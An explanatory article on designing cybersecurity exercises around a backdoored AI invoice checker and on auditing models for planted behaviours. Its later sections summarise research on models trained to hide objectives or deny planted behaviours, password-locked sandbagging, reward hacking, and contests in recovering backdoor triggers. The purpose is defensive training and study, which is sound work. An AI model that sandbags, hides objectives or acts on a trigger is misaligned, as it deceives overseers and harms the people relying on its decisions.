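Tabletop exercises usually cover a long quiet period with a time jump, in which the scenario clock skips days or months while the players do nothing. CISA's package on a compromised supplier, for example, includes a six-month jump. When a jump covers dormancy, the players have to accept that they noticed nothing during months of routine. The jump before the fourth act of GridEx VII was different because it skipped part of the aftermath, when the participants would have known what they were working on.

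That can be unfair to players who made good decisions before the jump. Suppose they decide in April to check 50 randomly chosen invoices by hand each month. The office handles about 6,000 invoices a month, so the August sample has less than a 1 per cent chance of including the single forged one, and the control team can fairly announce in November that the samples found nothing. But if the players decide to telephone the department concerned before paying any new supplier, that call would expose the invented bridge survey in August, before any money left the city. The control team should prepare a version of the scenario in which this happens, or the players will learn that their precautions don't count.

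The date the clock stops is also a clue. If the facilitator jumps from 14 April to 5 August, the players know that something happens on 5 August. Regular stops reveal less. The clock could stop for ten minutes on the first Monday of every second month, with a short list of routine business. At some stops nothing important would happen, and the players would not know which ones until later.

Time jumps are much less useful in functional exercises. PJM used the real November date and time throughout its GridEx VIII drill, but it ran its simulators from a snapshot of the grid taken at 6 a.m. on 4 September and held the temperature at 77°F. The date mismatch matters little to operators balancing supply and demand, but it would be a serious problem in the finance office, where players searching a September copy of the ledger for October's payments would find none.

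### Scheduling the activation

Once play begins, the control team can activate the backdoor at a fixed time, at a random time, or in response to what the players do.

Large exercises have strong reasons to use fixed times. PJM set a deadline of 5 September for injects and froze them on 30 September, 49 days before the main drill. When hundreds of organisations take part, they need to see related events at the same moment, and a facilitator cannot improvise for all of them. Fixed times also make results comparable: if ten finance offices each receive the forged invoice at 10.40, an evaluator can fairly compare how long they take to question it. But players may have heard the schedule from a colleague, or guess that nothing important will happen just before lunch.

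A random draw prevents the control team from choosing a convenient moment, but copying the natural rate of a rare trigger doesn't work. One of the 50 banks expects an activation every 500 days on average. Over a scenario period of 200 days, the chance that it has none is

$$e^{-200/500} \approx 0.67$$

Two in three exercises would therefore contain no activation. The designer can instead decide that exactly one activation will occur and draw only its date. If the trigger appears at a constant rate, every day in the period is equally likely, so the designer can simply pick a numbered slip from a box. Drawing the date before the exercise leaves time to write the matching log entries and emails.

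Drawing the activation time during play creates more suspense but also more work for the control team. If the facilitator rolls a die every half hour for six hours and the backdoor activates the first time a 6 comes up, there is an 11 per cent chance that it never activates in the twelve rolls. The team needs material for every possible start, including one so late that the players have only minutes to respond. The method makes sense for a trigger that users set off by accident, but it is hard to justify when an attacker sends the marked invoice on purpose.

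An attacker who sends the trigger can adapt to events, so the control team may want to time the activation according to what the players do. For example, it might send the forged invoice after the players stop checking large payments by hand. The control team should base this timing only on information that the attacker could have. The attacker can see whether an invoice was paid and how long payment took, but can't hear a player voice a suspicion, so a facilitator who hears one should not send the forgery sooner because of it.

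Players can also prevent an activation that the script depends on. In Liberty Eclipse, the attacking team had some passwords in advance and code already in place to run later, which let it show a complete attack in a short exercise. Some participants thought this was cheating, and some changed the passwords without following the exercise's change-request procedure. Culler recommends explaining such arrangements better at the outset and warns that participants learn less if they block the attackers at the first sign of access.

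That advice suits an exercise that trains people to recognise an attack, but in a backdoor exercise the control team should be more willing to let the players win. If the finance office suspends the checker after the duplicate invoice in June, it has done what its managers would want. Forcing the activation anyway would teach the staff that acting early is useless. The control team can instead accept the success and move the forged invoice to a neighbouring city that uses the same product. The players then have to decide whom to warn and what to tell them, so the rest of the day is still useful.

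### When players think they have contained it

A backdoor can act again after the players believe they have dealt with it. Culler describes a similar case in the May 2023 attacks on Danish energy companies, in which intruders exploited flaws in a common make of firewall. One company chose not to install the security update, and different attackers compromised it repeatedly over the following days. Another did not know it had the firewalls, much as an office may not know which base model is inside the products it buys.

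In an exercise, the simplest method is to resend the marked invoice about an hour after the players declare the problem contained, whatever they have done. The result then depends on their earlier actions.

| The players' measure | Result when a marked invoice arrives again |
|---|---|
| They switch the checker off and review invoices by hand | A clerk decides, and may still be deceived by a good forgery |
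| They restore a copy of the product from September | The city pays, because the backdoor has been there since April |
| They block the exact pattern in the reference number | The city may pay if the attacker varies the pattern and the trigger is inexact |
| They accept a retrained model from the supplier | Either result is plausible |
| They switch to another product built on the same base model | Either result is plausible if the tampering was in the base model |

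Experiments on whether backdoors survive further training have produced conflicting findings, so the control team should settle the last two results before play, either by choosing them or by drawing them at random. If the team waits until the players have acted, it will be tempted to choose whichever result makes the better story.

A second activation is only fair if it exposes a real gap. If the players' containment is sound, the second invoice should fail, and the facilitator should tell them in the debrief that it arrived and that their containment stopped it. The players also need time to respond, so a forged invoice that gets through ten minutes before the end tests little.

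The second activation can also come after a time jump. The control team moves the clock forward a month and gives the players a repaired checker that has worked well since its return. By then the extra manual checks have cost the office four weeks of overtime, and the players have to decide whether to keep them. Once they have decided, the control team sends the invoice.

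## Backdated injects and the hidden timeline behind them

Suppose play in the finance office begins on 20 November, with the auditor's question about the bridge survey. Players who investigate will soon ask for older documents, such as the log entry for 5 August, the contract from April or the complaint about the duplicate invoice. None of these exists, so the control team has to write each one, backdate it and hand it over as if it had been in the files all along.

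### Two dates on one document

A backdated inject has two dates on the scenario clock, the date it carries ($c$) and the date players receive it ($s$). For an ordinary inject the two are nearly the same, as with an email that arrives a minute after someone sends it. For the log entry, $c$ is 5 August and $s$ is 20 November, so players can reasonably ask what happened to the entry in the 107 days between.

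Planners need to add a column to the master scenario events list for the date printed on a backdated document. FEMA's current doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, gives each entry in the list a scenario time. An earlier manual in the same series, DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume V* (2005), also gives each entry a real delivery time. Neither has a field for the printed date.

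A background briefing also describes the past, but it tells players before play what they are supposed to know already. DHS recommends including background on the adversary, drawn only from public information, in the plan that players receive, so that controllers don't have to deliver many injects in the first hours or days. A backdated inject contains something the organisation had but the players had not read or not understood. The April contract belongs in the briefing for the manager who signed it, but it can be a backdated inject for a lawyer who has never seen it.

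A time jump moves the scenario clock and doesn't have to involve any documents. But it leaves a period that players didn't play through, so a control team that jumps from April to November should expect players to ask for documents from the summer.

A backdated inject is harder to tell from a change made to the story after play has begun, because the players receive an old-looking document in both cases. The difference is whether the event was already in the hidden timeline, the control team's dated record of everything that happened in the scenario. Suppose the players read the April contract at eleven o'clock, find no clause on reporting incidents and spend an hour with the city's lawyer. At two o'clock the control team wants the supplier to cooperate faster, so it writes an amendment dated May that contains such a clause. The players have wasted an hour through no fault of their own.

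Some additions to the timeline are unavoidable, because players ask questions nobody foresaw. DHS accepts that moves by the players and the opposing team can create "additional truths" during play. It assigns a controller, the Ground Truth Advisor, to track them and vet every unscripted inject. A reasonable rule is that the control team may fill gaps in the timeline but may not change anything the players have already relied on.

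Facilitators can often give the team what it needs without a backdated inject. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) describes RéSISTeCC, a crisis exercise of about seven hours with a technical team and a strategic team. Its facilitators sometimes force an inject as if it came from the strategic team, so that the technical team can carry out a task. The invented order is given in the present, so it doesn't contradict anything that happened in the spring.

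### Records, logs, recollections and notices

Backdated injects come in several kinds, which last for different lengths of time and go wrong in different ways.

| Kind | Example in the finance office | How long it lasts | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The approval form for installing the checker | Often years | Shows what someone signed, not what they checked |
| Log | The entry for 5 August | Until automatic deletion | May leave out what the model actually read |
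| Recollection | A clerk remembers the duplicate invoice | As long as the clerk stays | Vague about dates, and sometimes wrong |
| Notice from an outsider | The supplier's September email about an update | The sender may have a copy after the city deletes its own | Contains only what the sender knew or chose to tell |

Recollections are useful when the logs no longer exist. Someone in the simulation cell can play a clerk who says that a strange invoice came in "before the holidays", which gives the players a period to search but no exact date. The actor needs a card stating what the clerk knows. Without one, they will improvise an answer that contradicts the rest of the evidence.

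The control team can send old documents at planned times or wait until players ask for them. The trainers in *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of how to build incident-response training, gave general context and expected trainees to request the evidence. Many trainees found the planted signs well within the time allowed and wanted more logs to analyse, so the trainers' second scenario, which included supply-chain attacks, added sources such as mail-server logs and a list of running services. Waiting for requests suits a backdoor exercise because it shows whether anyone thinks to ask for the August log. The control team then needs to have the log ready, or know that it no longer exists.

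Writing this material can take a lot of work. *EviPlant* (2017) estimated that creating believable digital traces for a class takes experts days or weeks. *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* (2023) cites earlier work in which building a realistic case involved writing a storyboard and simulating a user's actions over several months. The finance office handles about 200 invoices a day, so 180 days of logs would contain 36,000 entries, of which two or three matter. A short program can generate the rest. It takes less work to ask players what they want to search for and give them only the result, but then they don't have to find anything among ordinary entries.

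### Writing the past before the injects

The safest approach is to settle what happened before deciding what players will see. DHS's 2005 manual works this way because it covers prevention exercises, which need a dated history because police and intelligence analysts try to notice an attack while someone is still preparing it. The manual describes a "predated" attack scenario with seven stages, from the event that first motivates the attackers to their review of the attack afterwards, and allows for research on targets months or years earlier. This history is part of the ground truth, from which planners then derive the events list.

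The 2005 manual also restricts the ground truth to controllers, evaluators and the opposing team, which suits an exercise about a hidden compromise better than the wide distribution in FEMA's 2020 table.

Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, separates the two steps formally. An incident model describes what happened:

$$I = (V, O, D, R_I)$$

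Here $V$ is the set of events, $O$ the things involved, such as users and computers, $D$ the evidence, and $R_I$ the relations between them, including which event caused which. An exercise model describes how the incident reaches the players:

$$E = (A, H, T, Q, R_E)$$

$E$ contains alerts $A$, timeline entries $H$, tasks $T$, assessment questions $Q$ and the relations $R_E$ that order them. A set of links, $R_C$, connects $I$ and $E$, and the whole exercise is $M = (I, E, R_C)$. In a backdoor exercise, $I$ corresponds to the hidden timeline and $E$ to the events list. Events that the players never learn about are in $I$ but have no link to $E$.

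Keeping the injects separate from the hidden timeline allows a program to check one against the other. Härer built a ransomware exercise with eight events, six pieces of evidence and seven alerts, then planted four errors in it. The checking program caught all four: a task that pointed to non-existent evidence, an event placed before its cause, a question with no expected answer, and an alert with an altered computer address. It reported no errors in the correct version. The program already had a check for each planted error, so the result shows that the checks work but not how many of a real planner's mistakes they would catch.

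Härer let a language model write only the descriptions of the seven alerts. Times, addresses and the order of events came from the incident model, and the program did not check the descriptions against it. A control team that uses AI to write backdated emails should likewise not let the AI set these details, and should have a person check every email for stray dates.

### Four checks on a backdated inject

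Causes have to come before their effects. If event $i$ caused event $j$, then

$$t_i < t_j$$

This needs writing down because planners rarely write a scenario in the order it happens. They may begin with the forged payment, add a warning sign later, and then move the installation date to fit someone's schedule. If the installation moves from April to July, the backdoor can no longer have caused the checker to approve the duplicate invoice in June.

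The control team also needs a believable reason why nobody acted on the document earlier. The entry for 5 August is easy to explain, because it records an approval that looked like all the others that day and meant nothing until someone knew about the forgery. A supplier's email from July headed "urgent security warning" is much harder to explain. The control team could decide that it went to the address of an employee who had left, but would then need to add that departure to the timeline. It should not decide that one of the players received the email and ignored it, because that player would know it never happened and would probably dispute it at length.

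The document must still exist when players ask for it. If the organisation keeps that kind of record for $R$ days, the control team can hand it over only if

$$s - c \le R$$

With ninety-day logs, the entry for 5 August fails this check by 17 days.

Finally, the document must not contradict what players know about their own organisation. They know who was on leave in April, who can approve a purchase and what the approval form looks like. A form with the wrong signature will send them looking for an insider who isn't in the scenario. A colleague who isn't playing can usually catch such errors in a few minutes. If the scenario needs a fact that players know to be false, such as a supplier they have never hired, the facilitator should announce it as an assumption at the start, because players accept invented facts much more readily in a briefing than four hours into the exercise.

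### CISA's supplier and the seven months of traffic

Dates in a scenario can easily go wrong, as in CISA's *Tabletop Exercise Package Supply Chain/Vendor Compromise* (2024). The players' organisation hires a managed service provider (a company that runs computer systems for its customers) that turns out to have been compromised. The package is a template for two hours of discussion, and organisations can change its dates.

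| Scenario date | What players learn |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Criminals have attacked other service providers and their customers; the organisation is not affected "at this time" |
| Day 7 | The organisation hires a new provider and installs its platform, with no alerts |
| Day 8 | Data from several partners in the sector, some of whom recommended the provider, appears on the dark web |
| Day 10 | The IT department approves an update from the provider |
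| Day 182 | Staff cannot log in; that evening a security company suspects that the provider's customers had malware for up to two years |
| Day 185 | The IT department finds anomalous traffic over the past seven months |

Seven months is about 213 days, so the traffic began at about

$$185 - 213 = -28$$

Day −28 is five weeks before the organisation hired the provider, and the relationship had lasted only 178 days. The two-year figure doesn't resolve this, because it describes the provider's customers in general, and this organisation was not yet one of them.

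The date may be a mistake. The second half of the package is headed "6 months later", and a writer thinking of slightly more than six months could easily have put seven. Alternatively, somebody may have been in the network before the provider arrived. The earlier injects are consistent with this, since criminals were already attacking other providers on Day 1 and the organisation may have used a different one before. The traffic might also be unrelated to the malware.

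A mistake is more likely, because CISA promises players "no hidden agenda" and no trick questions, and its questions for Day 185 concern resources, outside help, communication and backups, not a second intruder. If the discussion stays on those questions, the error probably does no harm. But a careful player may do the subtraction, and the facilitator will then have to improvise an answer.

The answer affects what the players should do. CISA asks them when they would restore backed-up data and how they would check it first. If the provider brought the malware, a backup from Day 5 is safe from it. If the intrusion began on Day −28, that backup may contain the intruder's tools, and the organisation needs one at least a month older. The answer also determines whether ending the contract with the provider would help.

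A hidden timeline would have exposed the problem before anyone played. Whoever wrote it would have had to enter "anomalous traffic begins" with a date and a cause. The natural cause is the installation on Day 7, but the traffic begins on Day −28, so the entry fails the check that causes come before their effects. Härer's program makes this comparison, but only for dates entered as data. It would miss the seven months because they appear in a sentence.

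The timeline is easy to fix under either reading. Changing "seven months" to "five months" moves the start of the traffic to about Day 33, after both the installation and the update. A designer who wants the earlier intrusion can add an event on Day −28, such as a break-in through an account that the previous provider never closed, and a trace that players could find. The designer must also decide whether the malware came with the platform on Day 7 or the update on Day 10, because a backup from Day 8 is safe only if the malware came with the update. CISA notes in an appendix that new software may be compromised from the outset or by a later patch.

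The inject for Day 185 also depends on the organisation having seven months of traffic records. If it kept logs for only ninety days, the oldest entry would date from Day 95. The players would see anomalous traffic from the first entry and could not tell whether it had started on Day 10 or Day −28.

### What short logs leave out

The same thing happens in real investigations. When an intrusion has lasted nearly 400 days, as in the BRICKSTORM cases, ninety days of logs cover less than the last quarter of it. Kutscher advises organisations to keep logs for well over ninety days and to send network device logs to central, long-term storage, because the devices have little room for them.

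Deletion also continues during the investigation until someone orders it to stop. If the finance office keeps logs for 180 days, the oldest entry on 20 November is from 24 May, and the office loses another day of old entries each day. If the players don't order the deletion to stop and the control team jumps two weeks ahead, the control team should remove the oldest two weeks of entries and tell the players when they next search the logs.

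For an AI product, an investigator needs to know what the model read, what it answered and which version was running. The input may contain the trigger, the output shows whether the backdoor acted, and the version shows which other decisions are suspect. If the input has survived and someone still has the same version, the investigator can run the input again to see whether it produces the same approval. However, a supplier that hosts the model may have replaced that version months ago.

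Many logs will hold less than this. An entry such as "invoice 4471, approved" records the output but not the text the model read, which may have included the whole document and the product's instructions. The ledger still preserves the trigger if it is a pattern in the reference number, but the players need the original invoice if it is a phrase in the body.

European law will eventually require some of these records. Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires records relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring a system after its sale and monitoring its operation. The list doesn't mention prompts, outputs or model versions by name. Organisations that use a high-risk system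 must keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for companies that provide these systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a customer whose supplier hosts the model may have no logs to keep.

None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly,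 though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tool that checks suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk.

A designer therefore cannot assume that six months of logs exist just because a scenario is set in Europe. Before the postponement, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* listed proof of monitoring and log retention among the gaps expected in smaller firms. It is better to ask the organisation what logs it keeps, and to ask someone who has recently tried to retrieve them.

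### One model, four lenders

A fictional example shows the effect of different adoption dates. Four lenders, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each run their own copy of the same supplier's model to screen loan applications. An intruder tampers with the supplier's training data, and from version 2 onwards the model approves any application that contains a certain odd phrase. The control team's hidden timeline has 14 events.

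| No. | Date | Event | Caused by | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Supplier releases version 1, which is clean | – | Release note, stored copy |
| 2 | 2 February | Alder adopts version 1 | 1 | Contract, approval form |
| 3 | 3 March | Intruder alters the training data | – | Supplier's file-access log |
| 4 | 7 April | Supplier releases version 2 with the backdoor | 3 | Release note, stored copy |
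| 5 | 20 April | Birch adopts version 2 | 4 | Contract, test results |
| 6 | 1 June | Alder updates to version 2 | 2, 4 | Change record |
| 7 | 15 June | Cedar adopts version 2 | 4 | Contract |
| 8 | 6 July | Birch approves a marked application | 5 | Model log, loan file |
| 9 | 13 July | Alder approves a marked application | 6 | Model log, loan file |
| 10 | 31 August | Supplier releases version 3, trained further from version 2; the backdoor survives | 4 | Release note, stored copy |
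| 11 | 7 September | Cedar updates to version 3 | 7, 10 | Change record |
| 12 | 14 September | Dogwood adopts version 3 | 10 | Contract |
| 13 | 5 October | Dogwood approves a marked application | 12 | Model log, loan file |
| 14 | 16 November | After an audit, the supplier announces the tampering; play begins | 3 | Notice to all four lenders |

Every event comes after its causes. If two lenders hold the release note for version 2, both copies must carry the date 7 April, because players from different firms will compare documents. The control team decides before play whether the backdoor survives in version 3.

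The lenders keep their model logs for different periods. Subtracting each period from 16 November gives the earliest entry that can survive.

| Lender | Days on a backdoored version | Logs kept for | Earliest surviving entry | Marked application | Still in the model log? | Older version it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 168 | 90 days | 18 August | 13 July | No | Version 1, clean |
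| Birch | 210 | 180 days | 20 May | 6 July | Yes | None |
| Cedar | 154 | 365 days | 15 June | None | Nothing to find | Version 2, backdoored |
| Dogwood | 63 | 30 days | 17 October | 5 October | No | None |

Dogwood had the backdoor for the shortest time but still misses the log entry it needs by 12 days. Cedar has a complete log, but its search will find nothing because the attacker never sent it a marked application. Cedar's players cannot know this and may think their search failed. The facilitator should not correct them before the debrief.

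Only Birch has the marked application in its model log, and Birch will have trouble recognising it because the supplier's announcement doesn't include the trigger phrase. Birch could, for example, list approved loans on which the borrower has never made a payment and look for something odd in the applications. If it finds the phrase and tells Alder and Dogwood, they can search their loan files, which lenders keep for much longer than model logs. Those files contain the application but don't show which version of the model approved it, so Alder would have to work that out from its change record of 1 June.

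If all four lenders had kept their logs for six months, the marked applications at Alder, Birch and Dogwood would all still be in them, but if all four had kept them for only ninety days, only Dogwood's would remain. Birch's entry will be deleted on 2 January unless somebody stops it, so a time jump to mid-January could destroy the best evidence in the exercise.

Returning to an older version helps only a lender that has one from before the tampering. Alder, the first to adopt the model, is the only such lender, provided it kept its copy of version 1. Birch and Dogwood have no earlier version, and Cedar's is also backdoored. The supplier could offer version 1 to everyone, but three of the lenders have never tested it, and it may not accept their current application forms. Switching to it would also do nothing about loans they have already made.

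Alder can trust version 1 only if the supplier is right about when the tampering happened. Investigators of the SolarWinds attack moved its start back twice, and the control team can build in a similar correction. The supplier's first notice, on 16 November, could say that only version 3 is affected. Cedar would probably return to version 2 within the hour. In the afternoon, a second notice would report the file-access entry for 3 March and add version 2 to the warning. The hidden timeline would stay the same, because it included the 3 March entry from the beginning and only the fictional supplier was mistaken. Cedar players who asked in the morning how the supplier knew version 2 was clean would have had a good reason to wait.

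## Standing in for lost months in live technical tests

A control team can write five months of emails before a tabletop exercise and hand them over in a minute. Testers who attack live systems must actually break in, and they have only weeks to do it. European central banks have written detailed rules for compensating for this lack of time.

### Leg-ups in TIBER tests

TIBER-EU is a European framework for attacking a bank or other financial firm with its permission. Researchers study who might attack the firm and how. Hired testers then attack the firm's live systems and try to reach agreed targets, called flags. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and it keeps the test secret from the firm's defenders. This avoids a weakness of tabletop exercises, where players suspect everything because they know they are in an exercise.

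The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the simulated attack and notes that real attackers may have months to prepare. Twelve weeks would be long enough to wait out SUNBURST's timer of 12 to 14 days, but it is less than a third of the 263 days for which an early Orion customer could have been exposed.

The firm makes up the difference with leg-ups, which replace something a real attacker would have. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), from Norway's central bank, gives three reasons for granting one. To save time, the control team can tell testers the network addresses of their targets, which a patient intruder would eventually find. To save resources, it can supply a password that a richer attacker could afford to crack. The third reason is ethical. Testers may not use the cruel pretexts that criminals put in emails, so a member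 of the control team may open the testers' file on purpose.

Norges Bank prefers giving testers information to giving them access because information helps them less. Testers with a list of addresses must still break in, which a working account would let them skip. Before getting a time-saving leg-up such as the addresses, testers must normally have tried without it, and it must be fair to assume they would have succeeded with enough time. The control team may open the testers' file if earlier emails failed because staff didn't click, but not if the firm's software blocked the file.

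The ECB also allows a leg-up when the firm has stopped the testers, so that the test can continue. This doesn't replace lost time, because it takes the testers past a defence that worked. If they then reach the payment system, the firm learns about its inner defences but has no reason to think its outer ones are weaker than it believed.

Norges Bank says testers may need to start with a highly privileged account when simulating a supply-chain attack. Starting there skips everything from the intruder's entry at the supplier to the customer's adoption of the product. It is a sensible way to test how defenders respond to an active intruder, but it leaves out the dormant period.

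There are limits on the help the control team can give the testers. It may not disable security controls, because the test would no longer show what the firm can do. It also may not hand over a final target, because nothing would be left to learn, but it can give away an intermediate one, such as a set of passwords. Norges Bank also warns against giving testers access to critical accounts where a mistake could seriously harm the business, unless someone who knows the system well can guide them.

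The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires testers to list, before the attack begins, the leg-ups they may need and who will grant each one, how and by what deadline. The control team and the authority's test manager must approve every leg-up, and both the testers' report and the firm's summary must list those used. Without that list, a manager who reads that the testers reached the payment system in week nine cannot tell how far they got unaided. Tabletop reports would also benefit from listing every hint and time jump beside the results.

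### Giving a planted account an ordinary past

A leg-up lets the testers skip ahead in time, but it doesn't create the records that defenders would have accumulated over the skipped period. If the control team creates an account for the testers on Monday and they use it on Tuesday, the defenders may notice a new employee with unusual access and no history.

Norges Bank therefore advises making such accounts look ordinary. The account should have a common name, not the name of a tester whom defenders could look up online. An invented name should be checked in case it belongs to someone in cybersecurity. The control team should follow the firm's usual procedure, with a believable department, manager and set of permissions. If it needs several accounts, different people should request them at different times, because defenders who find one false account may search for others like it. Laptops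 should not be sent to the testing company's address.

An odd-looking account can distort the test in either direction. Defenders may suspect a test and watch the account more closely, or they may take it for a harmless test account and ignore it, which gives the testers an unfair advantage.

This is the live equivalent of a backdated inject, except that the account's creation date is real and only the reason for creating it is invented. To have an account that is months old, the firm must create it months before the test. Norges Bank suggests avoiding this wait by reusing the account of an employee who has just left, since that account already has a real history.

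Even so, a planted account's history contains only ordinary events. A real intruder would have left a few strange logins over the summer, which defenders might have overlooked. To test how its staff search old records for such signs, a firm needs a written scenario or a test that starts months earlier.

### Planting a harmless behaviour in a copy of a model

The equivalent for a model would be a harmless test behaviour that staff have to find. In the finance office, the supplier could provide a separate copy of the invoice checker that adds an irrelevant word to its comments under one undisclosed condition. Staff would test this copy on old invoices, using computers with no connection to the payment system.

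A behaviour planted in the working invoice checker could affect real payments, and testers could not be sure of removing it afterwards. If they plant it in an isolated copy instead, they can reverse the test by deleting the copy. The ECB requires testers to plan for backups that may contain their tools, and the same precaution applies here, because a forgotten copy could later end up in use.

The rules on leg-ups carry over fairly directly.

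| | TIBER test | Search for a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Help to give first | Information about systems | The kind of behaviour to look for |
| Stronger help | An account inside the network | The model's files, or a clean copy for comparison |
| Forbidden help | The final target, or a disabled control | The trigger, or switched-off logging |
| What to report | Every leg-up granted | Every hint, and when staff received it |

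Staff should also receive a model with nothing planted in it, so that the control team can count false alarms. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) uses two similar models that perform almost equally well on harmless data, but only one has learned a hidden harmful behaviour. Staff who guess which model in such a pair was altered will be right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that they can detect the change. They would guess correctly five times in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

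The control team should settle and record the answer before the test starts. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a contest with seven models: one for teaching, five decoys and one with an undisclosed trigger. Before the launch, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, a code that later lets anyone check that they haven't changed it. For an office exercise, the control team could put the answer in a sealed envelope instead.

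An organisation doesn't have to plant anything itself to practise, because several research groups have released altered models for this purpose.

### Blind trials with hidden objectives and hidden weaknesses

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known blind trial in March 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined a model without knowing what its developers had trained into it, and that three found its hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without fulfilling the task's purpose.

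A model with a hidden objective may pursue it in many situations, so investigators can collect evidence from ordinary conversations. The backdoor in the city's invoice checker gives no such evidence until someone supplies the trigger. Three successes out of four are therefore encouraging for investigations of a model's general aims, but they are little evidence that investigators could find a rare trigger.

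The newer results from Sheshadri and colleagues show how much this difference matters. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and trained the models not to admit them. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Through chat alone, it reliably identified constant flattery but rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, the investigator identified this second behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

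The trial in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had a much worse result. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

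After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five harmless without examining them.

The measure suggested earlier for sector exercises, the share of bad models suspected minus the share of clean ones, makes the first result clearer. It comes to

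$$h - f = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{3}{3} = -0.5$$

so the searchers were more suspicious of the harmless models than of the sandbaggers. With only five models and one team of searchers, this is not an estimate of how often such searches fail. It does show that skilled people with a lot of time can be misled by harmless oddities.

The searchers had an easier task than the finance office would in one respect. The password switched the bad behaviour off, so the two sandbagging models performed poorly on the affected tests from the start. With an ordinary backdoor, the model behaves normally until a trigger switches the bad behaviour on.

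### Public contests in finding backdoors

Contests resemble the invoice checker more closely, because entrants look for an actual trigger. In a 2024 contest described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) gave entrants five models, each with a secret phrase that made it answer harmful requests. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and they had a program that scored how harmful each answer was. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the phrases contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

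Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One entrant found the phrase "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by one exclamation mark. The top two teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models, which Rando and colleagues consider unrealistic because a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same origin but different backdoors. The organisers had also poisoned a quarter of the relevant training data to make the backdoors strong. They doubt that such contests contribute much to research.

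On one model, the winning team also found a phrase that worked better than the planted one and had nothing in common with it. An input that makes a model misbehave may therefore not be the attacker's trigger. If the finance office blocked a pattern found this way, the forged invoices could still get through.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street made its contest harder, offering three models with 671 billion parameters each and a smaller warm-up model. The firm told entrants that each model had a trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior", but not what the behaviour was, according to its announcement, quoted in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model, according to the firm's update as reported by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, but nobody fully solved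 the other two.

Many entrants found false triggers. tushard noticed that the first model wrote a less secure login check when its instructions gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026. This closely resembled the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but the real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation run on a grid. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, announced solutions to all three large models on 23 March, but the firm's count contradicts this claim. zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes finding many strange outputs and having no principled way to tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary quirk.

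Players in an exercise will have the same difficulty, so the control team should decide beforehand what counts as finding the trigger. A reasonable standard is that the behaviour appears repeatedly with the suspected trigger, disappears when players change a relevant detail, and never appears in a clean copy of the model. The clean copy is worth including because tushard's false lead passed the first two parts of this test.

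### What a planted weakness can measure

A sceptic can object that none of this shows whether an organisation would detect a real backdoor, because the people who plant the behaviour decide how hard it is to find, and the searchers know there is probably something to look for. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues support the first point. The investigator's success rate, averaged across its tools, was 51.3 per cent on models trained in the way that was easiest to detect and 22.2 per cent on those trained in the way that was hardest. Both groups of models had the same 14 behaviours, but they differed both in how the researchers had planted the behaviours and in how they had trained the models not to admit them. Nobody knows which combination of methods a future attacker's backdoor would resemble.

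The usual reply is that a planted behaviour measures the search once suspicion exists. In the banks' example, the chance $d$ of tracing an activation to the model combined two figures: staff questioned one bad payment in five, and one in ten of those inquiries led to the model. A planted behaviour can test only the second figure. Suppose staff find it half the time. If a real backdoor were equally easy to find, $d$ would be

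$$d = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

and the banks would discover the backdoor in 100 days on average instead of 500. If it were harder to find by the same ratio as in AuditBench, $d$ would be about 4.3 per cent and discovery would take about 230 days. So the sceptic is right that the test gives no reliable detection rate, but a bank could still learn whether its searches are anywhere near good enough.

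The one-in-five figure needs a different test, in which staff don't know that anything is wrong. The control team could run it without altering a model, by entering a small, already approved invoice for an obviously useless service, payable to an account the organisation owns, and seeing whether anyone questions it. As in a TIBER test, only a few people should know about the exercise.

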